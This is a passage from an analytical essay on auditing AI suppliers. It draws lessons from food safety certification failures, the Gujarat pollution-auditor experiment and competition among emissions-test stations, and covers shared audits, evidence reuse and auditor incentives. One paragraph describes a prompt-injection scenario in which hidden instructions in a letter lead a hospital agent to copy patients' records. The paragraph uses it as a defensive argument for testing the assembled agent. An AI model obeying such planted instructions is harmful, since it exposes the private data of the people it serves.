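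They also assume that inspectors miss violations but never invent them. The inspectors they interviewed confirmed this, but inspectors would be unlikely to admit to inventing violations. If some morning citations are for trivial or doubtful faults, part of the afternoon decline in citations is harmless.

The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, measures tiredness by the time an inspector has already spent inspecting that day, not by the number of inspections. It reports the same pattern, but the 3.15% figure comes from the 2017 draft. In the published version's best case, inspectors would detect 11% more violations. Only part of that gain comes from reducing tiredness, because the best case also doubles the extra strictness that inspectors show after visiting a bad kitchen. In the draft, removing both effects of the daily schedule would have increased the violations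 detected by only about 4.5%.

Ibanez and Toffel, in *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, calculate that hospital admissions for foodborne illness would fall by 44% in the best case. This relies on an earlier study of Los Angeles restaurants, where a 5% improvement in inspection scores was associated with a 20% fall in admissions. If the newly found violations mattered half as much as those inspectors already find, the estimate would fall to 22%. Both figures are large extrapolations from one city's experience, and the finding about inspectors doesn't depend on them.

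The size of the effect may not carry over to certification audits. These inspections took about an hour each, and on four days out of five the inspector did three or fewer. An audit of a food processor normally lasts at least two days, and a deep audit of an AI developer can take months. Auditors probably also miss things late in a long day of reading policy documents, but nobody can estimate how often from restaurant inspections.

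### Tired suppliers are harder to study

Ibanez and Toffel did not measure how the restaurants' staff felt or how carefully they prepared. A supplier that answers the same questionnaire for the fourth time might copy old answers without checking them. It might also get better at keeping its records in order.

Their data weakly support repeating inspections. Inspectors cited 19% fewer violations at a business's third inspection in the sample than at its first. Earlier research on other kinds of workplace found that establishments improve as inspectors return, so the kitchens may really have become cleaner. But in these counties one authority returned to check on matters it had raised before, which is quite different from four customers asking the same questions in four formats.

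A recognition body could test for supplier fatigue by checking the first and fourth sets of answers that a supplier gives in a year against the supplier's own records and counting the errors in each. If the fourth set has no more errors than the first, supplier fatigue is a poor argument for recognition, though the cost of repeated audits would remain a good one.

### Why customers kept their own audits

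GFSI's slogan was "once certified, accepted everywhere" in 2011, but by 2021 it had become "once certified, recognised everywhere". The change matters to suppliers because a customer that accepts a certificate takes it in place of its own audit, but one that only recognises it can agree that it is valuable and still send an auditor.

GFSI's *Position on the complementary role of 3rd party and 2nd party audits* (May 2021) stated that people had misinterpreted the slogan as an ambition to replace customer audits. GFSI meant that a company should need only one recognised certification to demonstrate its food safety. This is partly fair, because Crandall and colleagues had also taken the older slogan to mean one recognised scheme for each company, a narrower promise than an end to customer audits. But customers' overlapping food safety audits were a large part of the burden that led retailers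 to set up GFSI, so suppliers had good reason to expect fewer of them.

Under GFSI's statement, certification covers hazard control, good hygiene practice, food fraud, deliberate contamination and incident handling. Customers' audits cover whatever is particular to the customer, such as product specifications, quality, product development and codes of conduct. At a biscuit factory, the retailer's auditor would check the size of the biscuits and the working conditions, and would leave the allergen plan to the certification body. An auditor who saw peanut dust under the conveyor could still raise it.

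The Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI) defended customer audits but argued that customers' own standards should not need to cover food safety again when the supplier has a recognised certificate.

The US Department of Agriculture offers audits of good agricultural practices on farms. It aligned them with regulations and the industry's usual requirements so that more buyers would accept them, but many still don't. *Buyers' Reluctance Toward USDA GAP Audit Programs* (2025) examines why, using surveys and interviews of buyers and service providers. Some buyers thought the audits were not strict enough, wanted a scheme with GFSI benchmarking, or distrusted the quality of the auditing. Others found the names confusing, did not know how the audits differed from private ones such as GLOBALGAP's, or had never had a supplier ask them to accept a USDA audit.

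These reasons need different remedies. Better names and a clear comparison would help a buyer who doesn't understand the scheme, but they would do little for one who distrusts the auditors, because that buyer wants to know what happened on the farm rather than which clauses the standard contains. An AI recognition body should ask customers why they want their own audit before trying to dissuade them.

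Large food customers now use add-ons, which are short sets of extra requirements that an auditor checks along with a recognised scheme. DNV offers them for Costco, McDonald's and McCormick. According to DNV, Costco expects suppliers to meet both the scheme and its own add-on, and a drinks manufacturer that supplied Costco and McDonald's halved its audit time by combining the two. This shows that add-ons are an established product, but one seller's account of one client is weak evidence of how quickly they have spread or how much time they usually save.

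Auditors may have halved the time by no longer asking questions twice, or by checking each requirement more quickly. Combined audits put more work into one visit, and Ibanez and Toffel's results are a reason not to leave a customer's add-on until late on the last afternoon. DNV describes itself as one of the few bodies approved for all three add-ons, so a supplier that wants a combined audit may have little choice of auditor.

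### A shared core and short add-ons for AI

The same arrangement could work for AI suppliers if the customers agree on it before the audits start. Suppose an insurer joins the bank, the hospital and the retailer as a fourth customer of the AI agent in the earlier examples. The four could proceed as follows:

1. Each customer lists the checks it wants. Together they mark those that concern the same object, the same version and a similar depth.
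2. The marked checks become the core audit, carried out once by an auditor whom all four accept. For each check, the auditor works to the depth that the most demanding customer needs.
3. Each customer writes an add-on for what is particular to its own use. The hospital might test for leaks of medical records, and the bank might ask who approves changes to the model.
4. The core auditor labels every piece of evidence with its scope, version and expiry date.
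5. Before starting an add-on, the assessor compares the labels with the agent as it is now. The assessor reuses whatever still applies and repeats only the checks that no longer do.
6. A customer that repeats a valid core check tells the other three why.

The last step takes almost no effort and is easy to forget. If the hospital repeats the access-rights check because it found a mistake in the core auditor's work, the bank should know. If the hospital repeats it out of habit, the others can ask it to stop.

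A label for one attack test might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | The customer-service agent, with the model release and instructions in use on 3 March |
| Tools | Can search orders; cannot issue refunds or open medical records |
| Method | 300 independent attacks that try to obtain another customer's order history |
| Result | No successful attack |
| Assessor | An outside firm, paid by the supplier |
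| Expiry | 3 June, or earlier if the model, tools or instructions change |

OpenAI has proposed a similar list for evaluations of frontier models. Assessors would disclose the system they tested, its access to tools, the software that ran the tests, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the resources available and the checks made on the results. The list doesn't include an expiry date, which an evaluation needs if someone else will rely on it months later.

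Different evidence should expire at different times. An incident plan could last a year if the supplier's staff and structure stay the same. A list of access rights is valid until those rights change. An attack test should expire at the next model release or after three months, whichever comes first. A single expiry date for the whole file would either force the supplier to repeat work that is still valid or leave outdated tests in force.

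### Evidence pass-through and where it breaks

The core audit lets one supplier's customers share evidence. Evidence can also pass along a supply chain, from the company that builds a model to the company that puts it in a product. The Appia Foundation, whose members include companies that build, use and assess AI, calls this evidence pass-through. Under its definition, a company that builds on a platform doesn't have to repeat what the platform's provider has already demonstrated, but remains accountable for its own role and use.

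Nemko Digital, one of Appia's founders, points out that a language model, the layer that adapts it, its integration into a business system and its final settings are separate parts, often with different owners. Appia's specifications are meant to give these parts common names, so that it is clear which part each piece of evidence covers. A company that configures an AI tool for recruitment would assess its own configuration and rely on the developer's evidence about the model.

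Other organisations also divide evidence by role. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* describes how to assess model governance, controls on training data, secure development and the management of a model over its life. The agent's supplier could use the results of such an audit instead of sending its own auditor to the model developer, which a small supplier could seldom arrange.

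Pass-through fails when the deployer changes something the earlier result depended on. Suppose the developer tests a model without any tools and finds that it never reveals personal records. The supplier then connects the same model to the hospital's patient database and instructs it to help callers find whatever they need. The developer's result may be accurate, but it applies only to the model without access to those records.

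| What changes | Evidence that can still pass through | Evidence to produce again |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier adds a tool | How the developer trains and secures the model | Access rights, and attacks that try to misuse the tool |
| The supplier rewrites the instructions | The same, plus unchanged access rights | Tests of what the agent refuses to do |
| The developer updates the model | The supplier's incident plan and staff training | Every test of the agent's behaviour |
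| The hospital uses the agent for a new purpose | Technical facts about the unchanged model | The risk assessment, and any test whose pass mark was set for the old purpose |

Appia's accountability rule rightly makes the supplier answer for a tool it adds. But the supplier also has to know which of the developer's findings the tool has invalidated, and it can't work this out from a certificate that gives only a model's name and a pass. So the developer has to state the conditions each finding depends on, as Brundage and colleagues want frontier auditors to do.

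Evidence about an agent's parts can also be insufficient even if nobody has changed them. Suppose one company tests the model and another tests the database tool with honest users, and both pass. An attacker then sends the hospital a letter containing hidden instructions. The agent opens the letter, treats the instructions as a request and uses the tool to copy other patients' records. Both test results were correct, but neither company tested the two parts together. The supplier therefore always needs at least one test of the assembled agent, however much evidence it has about the parts.

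It is also hard to know whether the agent in use is the one in the file. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, an open specification for hardware-backed evidence of what an AI system is running. AMD, Intel and Microsoft are among its supporters. The hospital could use such evidence to detect when the model no longer matches the label, but not to establish that the model on the label is safe.

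Pass-through existed only as a design when the Linux Foundation launched Appia in June 2026. The founders predicted lower costs but gave no figures. Early users could provide some figures by recording, for each assessment, how many findings they reused, how many they had to repeat and what had changed.

### How many days the core audit saves

Suppose each of the four customers wants a ten-day audit, and six of the ten days cover the same ground. Four separate audits take 40 days. With a shared core, the supplier has one six-day audit and four add-ons of four days each:

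6 + (4 × 4) = 22 days

The supplier saves 18 days, or 45%. In general, if *n* customers each want a *d*-day audit and *s* of those days are shared, the total falls from *n* × *d* to *s* + *n* × (*d* − *s*). The difference is (*n* − 1) × *s*, which here is 3 × 6. The supplier saves six days for each customer after the first who accepts the core.

The saving depends on everyone keeping to the arrangement:

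| What happens | Total days |
|---|---|
| Four separate audits | 40 |
| A shared core and four add-ons | 22 |
| Each add-on assessor also spends half a day studying the core report | 24 |
| The core takes two extra days to reach the depth the hospital needs | 24 |
| One customer refuses the core and insists on a full audit | 28 |
| Each add-on grows from four days to six | 30 |

The saving is most easily lost through growing add-ons, because each customer sees only its own two extra days while the supplier has to set aside all eight. If each add-on grew to eight and a half days, the supplier would be back to 40 days in total. The customers could agree on a maximum length and ask anyone who wants more to justify it to the others.

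Combining audits into one visit without removing any questions would save travel and some disruption, but the auditors would still need 40 days. A seller that promises fewer days should be able to list the checks it has dropped.

### When a second look is worth its cost

Some of the 18 days were useful, because four auditors who check the same thing may notice different faults. Suppose an auditor has a 60% chance of finding a particular serious fault. If four work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. With a single core audit, it falls to 60%. In practice the loss is smaller, because auditors who use the same checklist and read the same documents tend to miss the same faults.

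The customers can estimate whether a second audit is worth paying for. Its expected benefit is

*p* × *m* × *f* × *h*

where *p* is the chance that the agent has a serious fault, *m* the chance that the core audit missed it, *f* the chance that a second auditor finds a fault the first one missed, and *h* the harm that finding it would prevent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *p* is 5%, *m* is 40% and *f* is 50%. A second audit then has a 1% chance of catching a serious fault that would otherwise be missed. A leak would cost the hospital €5 million, so the second audit is worth €50,000 to it. The audit takes six more days at €2,000 each, or €12,000, so the hospital should pay for it. A leak would cost the retailer €200,000, so the same audit is worth only €2,000 to it, which is less than the audit costs.

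Suppose the hospital hires the same firm again, with the same checklist, and *f* falls to 10%. The benefit drops to €10,000, which is less than the cost. Whether a second audit is worthwhile can therefore depend on how much it differs from the first. The hospital would do better to hire another firm, ask it to use its own methods, and show it the first report only after it has finished. Ibanez and Toffel found that returning inspectors cited 11% fewer violations, which also favours a new person, although some of the kitchens may have improved since the inspector's first visit.

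A second look is most useful when a check relies heavily on judgement and a mistake could do severe harm, such as when an expert tries to extract medical records. Two auditors who compare the same list of access rights with the same system will nearly always agree, so the second adds little. The hospital could add a second attack team for two days without repeating the rest of the core, which would bring the total from 22 days to 24.

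For less dangerous products, the customers could pay for second audits of a random sample of suppliers. If 50 suppliers each save 18 days, they save 900 days in total. Giving ten of them a second six-day core audit would use 60 of those days. Neither the suppliers nor the first auditors would know in advance who would be chosen, so the auditors would have a reason to be careful in every audit.

The sample would also help to show how much the core audits miss. Suppose the first auditor finds 12 faults in an agent and the second finds 10, including 8 that the first also found. This suggests that the first auditor detects about 80% of faults, so the agent has about 15 in total. The two auditors found 14 different faults between them, so roughly one remains. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked animals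 turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is rough with so few faults, and it is too low if both auditors tend to miss the same ones. It becomes more useful when the customers combine results from many agents. If first auditors find 95% of serious faults, the customers can reduce the second audits. If first auditors find only half, the core audit needs more time or better auditors before anyone else relies on it.

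## Stopping schemes and auditors from competing on leniency

Auditors miss some faults because they lack time or skill, and others because they have a financial incentive not to find them. Suppliers pay and usually choose their auditors, so an auditor who fails many clients may lose work to a more lenient one. Mutual recognition can strengthen this incentive, because once buyers treat several certificates as equal, suppliers have reason to choose the one that is easiest to get.

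### Trying five auditors

Suppose five auditors work under recognised schemes, and each has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe AI agent. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the agent is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A supplier willing to try all five therefore has about a 41% chance of getting the agent certified. This practice, called auditor shopping, works even if every auditor is honest, as long as auditors occasionally make mistakes and the supplier can hide its earlier rejections.

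Shopping among auditors also makes the certificate worth less to buyers. Suppose one agent in five is unsafe, and each auditor independently passes 90% of safe agents and 10% of unsafe ones. If every supplier has a single attempt, about one certified agent in 37 is unsafe. If every supplier can try five auditors, each as strict as before, nearly all the safe agents get a certificate, but so do 41% of the unsafe ones, and about one certified agent in 11 is unsafe.

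At €12,000 an audit, five attempts cost €60,000, which may well be less than redesigning the agent. Suppliers can also learn from one another which auditors are lenient, instead of trying them at random. If one auditor passes 30% of unsafe agents and the other four pass 5%, the average is still 10%, but a supplier who knows this will start with the lenient one. That auditor gains clients, and the others have to decide how many they are willing to lose by staying strict.

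Scheme owners face similar pressure, because suppliers can move to another recognised scheme. An owner who requires more than GFSI's benchmark gets no extra recognition for it and has to rely on some buyers noticing.

### Peanuts and cantaloupes

The best-known failures of paid food audits happened in the United States. *Salmonella* from the Peanut Corporation of America made 691 people ill and killed nine, according to *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013). In March 2008, months before the first reported illnesses, the auditing firm AIB International gave the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating. In April a second firm, NSF Cook & Thurber, gave the plant 91 out of 100, according to Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009).

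A score of 91 counted as "excellent", but Supermarket News reported that it put the plant in the bottom quarter of NSF's audits that year. A buyer could therefore learn very little from the label.

Neither auditor discovered that the plant's own tests had found *Salmonella*. AIB's auditor checked that the plant had a testing programme but didn't ask for the results. NSF's auditor asked for them but never saw the positive ones. The FDA obtained those only by invoking a law against bioterrorism.

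Kellogg had relied on AIB's audits, and recalled more than 7 million cases of products at a cost of at least $65 million. Nestlé USA had sent its own inspectors, who found the Blakely plant filthy in 2002 and counted at least 50 dead mice in and around the same company's Texas plant in 2006 (Alonso-Zaldivar, 2009, *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak*). Nestlé USA didn't buy from the company and had nothing to recall. AIB rated the Texas plant "superior" in 2008. The plant could have improved in two years, but *Salmonella* turned up there in 2009.

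Payment doesn't explain everything that went wrong. State inspectors, whom the company did not pay, also found only minor problems at Blakely. A former manager said that the staff cleaned the plant thoroughly only before the annual inspections, so an auditor with no financial interest might also have missed the problems. Powell and colleagues write that the auditor was an expert in fresh produce who did not know that peanuts could carry *Salmonella*, but AIB's president said he had extensive experience with peanuts.

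On 25 July 2011, another auditor gave the packing shed of Jensen Farms, a Colorado cantaloupe grower, a score of 96%, again a "superior" rating. The first person fell ill six days later. The *Listeria* outbreak sickened at least 147 people and killed more than 33, according to barfblog's *Go to grocery, plenty of abuse*, which quotes the victims' lawyer Bill Marler. The official count in January 2012 was 146 cases and 30 deaths.

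The farm hired Primus Labs for the audit, and Primus subcontracted it to Bio Food Safety, whose website promised "quality service at an unbelievable price" (Food Safety News, 2011).

CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) summarises a congressional investigation. The auditor noted that the farm put no disinfectant in the water it used to wash the melons. The FDA later named the lack of disinfectant and a second-hand machine that had handled potatoes as probable causes of the contamination. The farm had bought the machine partly because Bio Food Safety's president, after auditing the farm in 2010, advised it to replace its old cooling equipment.

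The auditor took no points off for the untreated water. He took off ten for the lack of hot water at the hand-washing stations, which the victims argued should have meant automatic failure, according to Food Safety News' *The Primus Audit and its Failures and Victims’ Allegation* (2014). He gave full marks for floors without standing water. The FDA found in September that water could pool there, as Marler points out in *Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak*, but the victims conceded that the floor may have been dry on the day of the audit.

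Primus's president told the investigators that his firm assessed farms against the industry's baseline, and that pushing clients towards best practice would make it "a rogue element". Perishable Pundit's trade commentary, *Cantaloupe Crisis Analysis*, defends the auditors, arguing that neither the big retailers nor the FDA's guidance required disinfectant in water that a farm used only once. It estimates that over 80% of American packing houses would fail an audit against best practice. If the commentary is right about the guidance, even a strict auditor who followed the guidance would have had no reason to mark the farm down for its water. The requirements were too weak, and a better-paid or more independent auditor would not have changed them.

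### Neither audit came from a recognised scheme

Neither case is evidence that GFSI's benchmark led to a race to the bottom, because neither involved an audit under a scheme that GFSI recognised. Jill Hollingsworth, who ran the recognised SQF scheme, told Supermarket News that the peanut plants' audits were not the same as audits under accredited programmes like hers. She had an interest in distinguishing SQF from those audits, but a 2008 AIB International advertisement supports her claim by listing the firm's own inspection separately from audits under benchmarked schemes such as BRC. According to Perishable Pundit, Jensen Farms had Primus's standard audit, not its GFSI audit.

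A recognised scheme might not have prevented either outbreak. At the time, SQF also announced its audits in advance, let suppliers pay the auditors and didn't require auditors to do laboratory tests. SQF's auditors would have asked for the plant's test records, but NSF's auditors asked for them too. The recognised schemes also drew on some of the same people. AIB was already accredited for BRC, and SQF's list of licensed auditors included eight from AIB.

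A ban on consulting could have made more difference at Jensen Farms. The head of food safety at the supermarket chain Hannaford said one of GFSI's strengths was that an audit company cannot also act as a consultant. Under that rule, an auditor could still have reported that the old cooler was a risk, but could not have advised the farm on what to do about it.

A benchmark is also useless if buyers accept audits from unrecognised schemes. According to Perishable Pundit, Walmart apparently let Jensen Farms do without a recognised certificate in 2011, despite its 2009 rule on such certificates. Either the rule didn't cover the farm or nobody enforced it. A buyer of AI systems that asks for a recognised certificate should also check that its purchasing department doesn't accept a high score on some other audit instead.

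### How far the conflict of interest explains weak audits

In *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, Lytton and McAllister (2014) say that auditors competing for suppliers who want cheap certification can look less thoroughly for problems or understate the risk of those they find. AIB's failure to ask for test results resembles the first, and the mild scoring at Jensen Farms resembles the second, though ignorance or a weak standard could also explain either.

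Lytton and McAllister regard the conflict of interest as structural, meaning that it arises wherever the audited party pays the auditor, including in credit ratings and environmental audits. A recognition body has to change what auditors gain and lose, because choosing auditors of good character won't remove the conflict. Lytton and McAllister therefore compare oversight mechanisms by how well they counteract the incentive to be lenient.

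Powell and colleagues think conflict of interest is only one of several limits on audits. An audit covers a day or two of a plant's year. Its scope may leave out ingredient suppliers, as happened in 2007 with the snack Veggie Booty, whose manufacturer had an "excellent" rating. Companies that compare quotes often take the cheapest, which probably pays for the least time on site. The buyer may never read the report, and neither the auditor nor the supplier has to report even an automatic failure to regulators.

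They want buyers to add microbial tests and their own audits of suppliers, and to employ people who can interpret the results. They point out that buyers' own auditors found problems at the Peanut Corporation that the paid auditors had missed. They also cite a trial at the beef processor JBS, where auditors watched workers over remote video and compliance was consistently above 99%. Assessors could use an AI supplier's logs in a similar way if the assessor, not the supplier, chose which days to examine.

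Their collection of outbreaks at well-rated plants is weaker evidence against audits than it appears. As they acknowledge, most food businesses have had some kind of audit, so nearly any plant that causes an outbreak will have passed one. Judging whether audits work would require comparing outbreaks at plants with high and low scores, and they found no study that did this. The closest evidence concerns government inspections. Researchers who examined more than 160,000 restaurant inspections in Tennessee found no difference between the scores of restaurants with and without outbreaks. Those inspectors had no commercial reason to be lenient, so scores can fail to predict harm even without that incentive.

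### What happened in Gujarat when factories stopped choosing their auditors

A field experiment in India gives much better evidence about payment. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random. The other half kept hiring auditors as before. The changes were:

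- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges, who never audited these factories themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' received more money.

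Under the old system, auditors had been making up numbers. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but when engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, against 19% of the engineers'. Prices were further evidence, since factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

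The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Roughly three factories in ten submitted no report, and when Duflo and colleagues adjusted for this, the fall was 19 percentage points instead of 23. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully where the factory neither chose nor paid them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

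Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories. They had reason to worry about honest reports, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment.

Gujarat already had several safeguards that people propose for other industries. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. These rules achieved little while factories chose and paid the auditors and nobody checked the readings.

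Every factory in the reformed group got all the reforms, so the experiment can't show which was most effective. Duflo and colleagues think the reforms depend on one another. Higher fees alone would leave room for side payments, and back-checks alone would leave lenient auditors attractive to clients. They found some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped by itself. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries. AI assessors will seldom have a measurement as definite as a smoke reading to compare.

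### More garages, more passes

The experiment changed auditors' incentives but not the number of rivals they faced. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied the effect of rivals in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages and other licensed stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't compete on price. But they had a reason to compete by passing more cars, since owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

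Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so about one in 100 of the cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect.

Busy areas could have higher pass rates for other reasons, such as better-maintained cars. Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. They also tested for the effect where competition shouldn't matter. Stations that tested only their own fleets had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when rivals were near. The effect was also close to zero for cars from 2001 onwards, whose tests were harder to fake, and for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages. The study is observational, so another cause is possible, but it would have to produce the same pattern.

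New stations responded to nearby rivals more strongly than established stations did. 40% of new stations closed within a year, and most had little time to build a customer base. Many AI assessment firms are also new and need clients. A recognition body might therefore check a firm's first certificates more closely than its later ones, instead of waiting for complaints.

Both studies concern assessors who apply a single set of official requirements. Credit ratings are a closer comparison for rivalry between schemes, because each agency writes and applies its own criteria, much as the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard does for AI agents. Companies paid the agencies to rate them. Bennett and colleagues cite research by Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

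### When rivalry makes schemes stricter

Competition doesn't always have this effect. A study summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023), a corporate law forum, found that companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries, and concluded that competition deters misconduct. This is compatible with the New York results if the customers want different things. A car owner wants the garage to cheat, while a company's customers and investors usually gain nothing when workers are injured and may leave if they hear about it.

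Forest certification is the usual example of competition between schemes raising standards. Environmental groups and their allies founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. Forest owners and timber companies responded with their own schemes, many of which now belong to the FSC's main rival, PEFC. The American industry's scheme began without independent audits and added them later, while campaigners were comparing it unfavourably with the FSC and pressing large retailers to prefer FSC timber. Critics have also accused the FSC of relaxing rules to keep companies from leaving, so competition may have weakened its standards too. Nobody can observe what the industry's schemes would have required without the FSC.

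| Market | Who chooses | What the chooser wants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests in New York | The car's owner | A pass | More rivals, more undeserved passes |
| Pollution audits in Gujarat before the reform | The factory | A low price and a reading below the limit | Invented readings |
| Forest certification | The timber company, under pressure from retailers and campaigners | A label that critical buyers will accept | The American industry's scheme added independent audits |

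Competition between schemes is more likely to raise standards if the people who rely on a certificate can see how schemes differ, care about the difference and can refuse the weaker one. Recognition limits their ability to refuse, because its purpose is to have buyers accept any certificate above the floor. The hospital in the earlier examples could keep some of the pressure to raise standards by announcing that it prefers suppliers whose scheme publishes its attack test results. It would still accept the others, so no supplier would need a second certificate.

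Another option is to remove competition among assessors. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* found that 27 American states used several private firms for emissions tests, 11 ran the stations themselves and one licensed a single private firm. A sole assessor can't lose customers to a more lenient rival, but it may become slow and expensive, and if it overlooks a kind of attack, no other assessor will be looking for it.

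### Assigning and paying AI assessors

The Gujarat reforms would be fairly easy to copy for ordinary AI products. Suppose 50 suppliers each need a core audit that costs €12,000. They pay the total of €600,000 to the recognition body, which assigns assessors at random and pays them all the same fee for the same work. A supplier may object to an assessor who works for a competitor or lacks a necessary skill, but has to give its reasons in writing. Otherwise it could keep objecting until it got the assessor it wanted.

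An auditor's fee has to cover the work. In Gujarat, the low market price for audits suggested that auditors were skipping measurements, and a recognition body could look for the same sign in AI. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of the lightest frontier audit at $300,000 or more, so the body would have reason to question an offer to do one for $50,000.

Random assignment is harder for frontier developers because few assessors are qualified. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and they wanted more work than the researchers had to give. If only three firms can audit a frontier model, and one has the developer as an investor while another helped design its safety tests, conflicts of interest leave only one firm to assign. The White House's year-end deadline for hiring outside auditors is likely to make demand grow faster than the supply of experts.

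In a small market, each client also provides a larger share of an assessor's income. A garage with thousands of customers loses little when one leaves, but an assessor with five equally large clients loses a fifth of its income. Central payment would help even if the developer and the recognition body had to agree on the assessor. But if five developers fund the whole pool, any of them can threaten to withdraw, so a law or a contract with large buyers would have to make payment compulsory.

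Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and a waiting period for people who move between the industry and audit firms. The waiting period would further shrink the pool of auditors, at least at first. They suggest that organisations without all the necessary skills form joint teams, which would let a firm with a conflict of interest on one topic work on another.

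### Repeat tests by a second assessor

Back-checks don't require anyone to change who pays the first assessor, so buyers could introduce them sooner. Suppose an assessor would gain *g* by passing an unsafe agent, mainly by keeping the client. Let *q* be the chance of a back-check, *d* the chance that it exposes the fault, and *L* what the assessor then loses. Leniency is a bad bet if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *g*

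If a false pass has a 20% chance of being back-checked, as in Gujarat, a back-check has a 60% chance of exposing it, and the client is worth €60,000 in future fees, *L* has to be more than €500,000 to deter the assessor. A fine of €50,000 would not be enough, but exclusion from a scheme that brings in €1 million a year would be. An assessor that gives ten false passes has a 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%, chance of being exposed at least once.

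An honest assessor can fail a back-check by bad luck. Suppose an agent gives in to 0.5% of attacks and survives a run of 300 independent ones. In a second run of 300, at least one attack will succeed 78% of the time, and the agent will fail. Duflo and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging each auditor's errors over many readings. A recognition body should likewise look for assessors whose results are consistently more favourable than the second assessor's, and not punish anyone for a single mismatch.

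Both assessors must also test the same version of the AI system. Engineers in Gujarat usually returned within about ten days, but an AI supplier could change its model in that time, so it should keep a copy of the version the first assessor tested, with the same tools and instructions. University laboratories or government AI institutes could do the second tests, provided they don't sell first audits to the same suppliers.

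### A public record of failed audits

Auditor shopping depends on hiding failed audits from buyers. In the example with five auditors, suppose a supplier fails four times and then passes, without changing its agent. The probability of that sequence is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 6.6%, for an unsafe agent and 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.009%, for a safe one. If one agent in five is unsafe to begin with, a buyer who sees the whole record can be more than 99% sure that this agent is unsafe. A buyer who sees only the certificate, and assumes it came from a first attempt, would put the risk at about 3%.

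Assessors would have to register each audit when it starts. Otherwise a supplier could stop an audit the day before the result and report no failure. The record should also show what the supplier repaired between attempts, since a supplier that fails, fixes the fault and then passes has used the audit as intended. Suppliers would still be free to pay someone for a private trial run, as long as it could not lead to a certificate.

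Disclosure is inexpensive and needs no law if buyers insist on it. But it may lead suppliers to avoid strict assessors for fear of failing publicly, so it works better when the recognition body also assigns the assessor.

### Making auditors liable

An auditor who had to compensate victims would have a reason to be careful. *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* examines this remedy for food. Costco's head of food safety complained to Garry, a trade journalist, that auditors refused to insure their audits and said they weren't accountable for what happened when they weren't there. The auditors have a point, because conditions in a plant can change within days of an audit. An AI assessor could have less room for this defence if its report identified the exact version it tested and someone had kept a copy of that version.

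Lawsuits are slow, though. Almost three years after the cantaloupe outbreak, victims were still in court, and some who had survived the infection had since died. A victim has to prove that the auditor was careless and that better work would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when several companies contributed to a failure. The damages from a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would far exceed an audit firm's assets. Unlimited liability could also drive scarce assessors out of the market. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice, designed to leave no gap in liability, so that a careless assessor would still have to pay damages.

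### An oversight body for frontier auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors". The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was created by a 2002 law to oversee the auditors of American public companies. Duflo and colleagues say the board can decide who may audit, investigate and set fines. They note that Congress did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of it.

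Unlike whoever licenses evaluators, such a body would mostly re-examine finished audits. Gujarat's experience suggests that this re-examination is the part to fund. The regulator there already had the power to remove dishonest auditors, but it reviewed their reports mostly as a formality. McAllister (2014), in *Harnessing Private Regulation*, similarly advises government agencies that rely on private assessors to commit to overseeing them and to secure access to information for themselves and the public.

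The oversight body's own income needs protection too. If auditors could choose among several oversight bodies and paid the one they chose, those bodies would compete on leniency themselves. A single body funded by a compulsory levy avoids that, but it has no rival to expose its mistakes. Brundage and colleagues separately propose that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public analyses of how good audits and auditors are, which would give outsiders some way to check the body's work.

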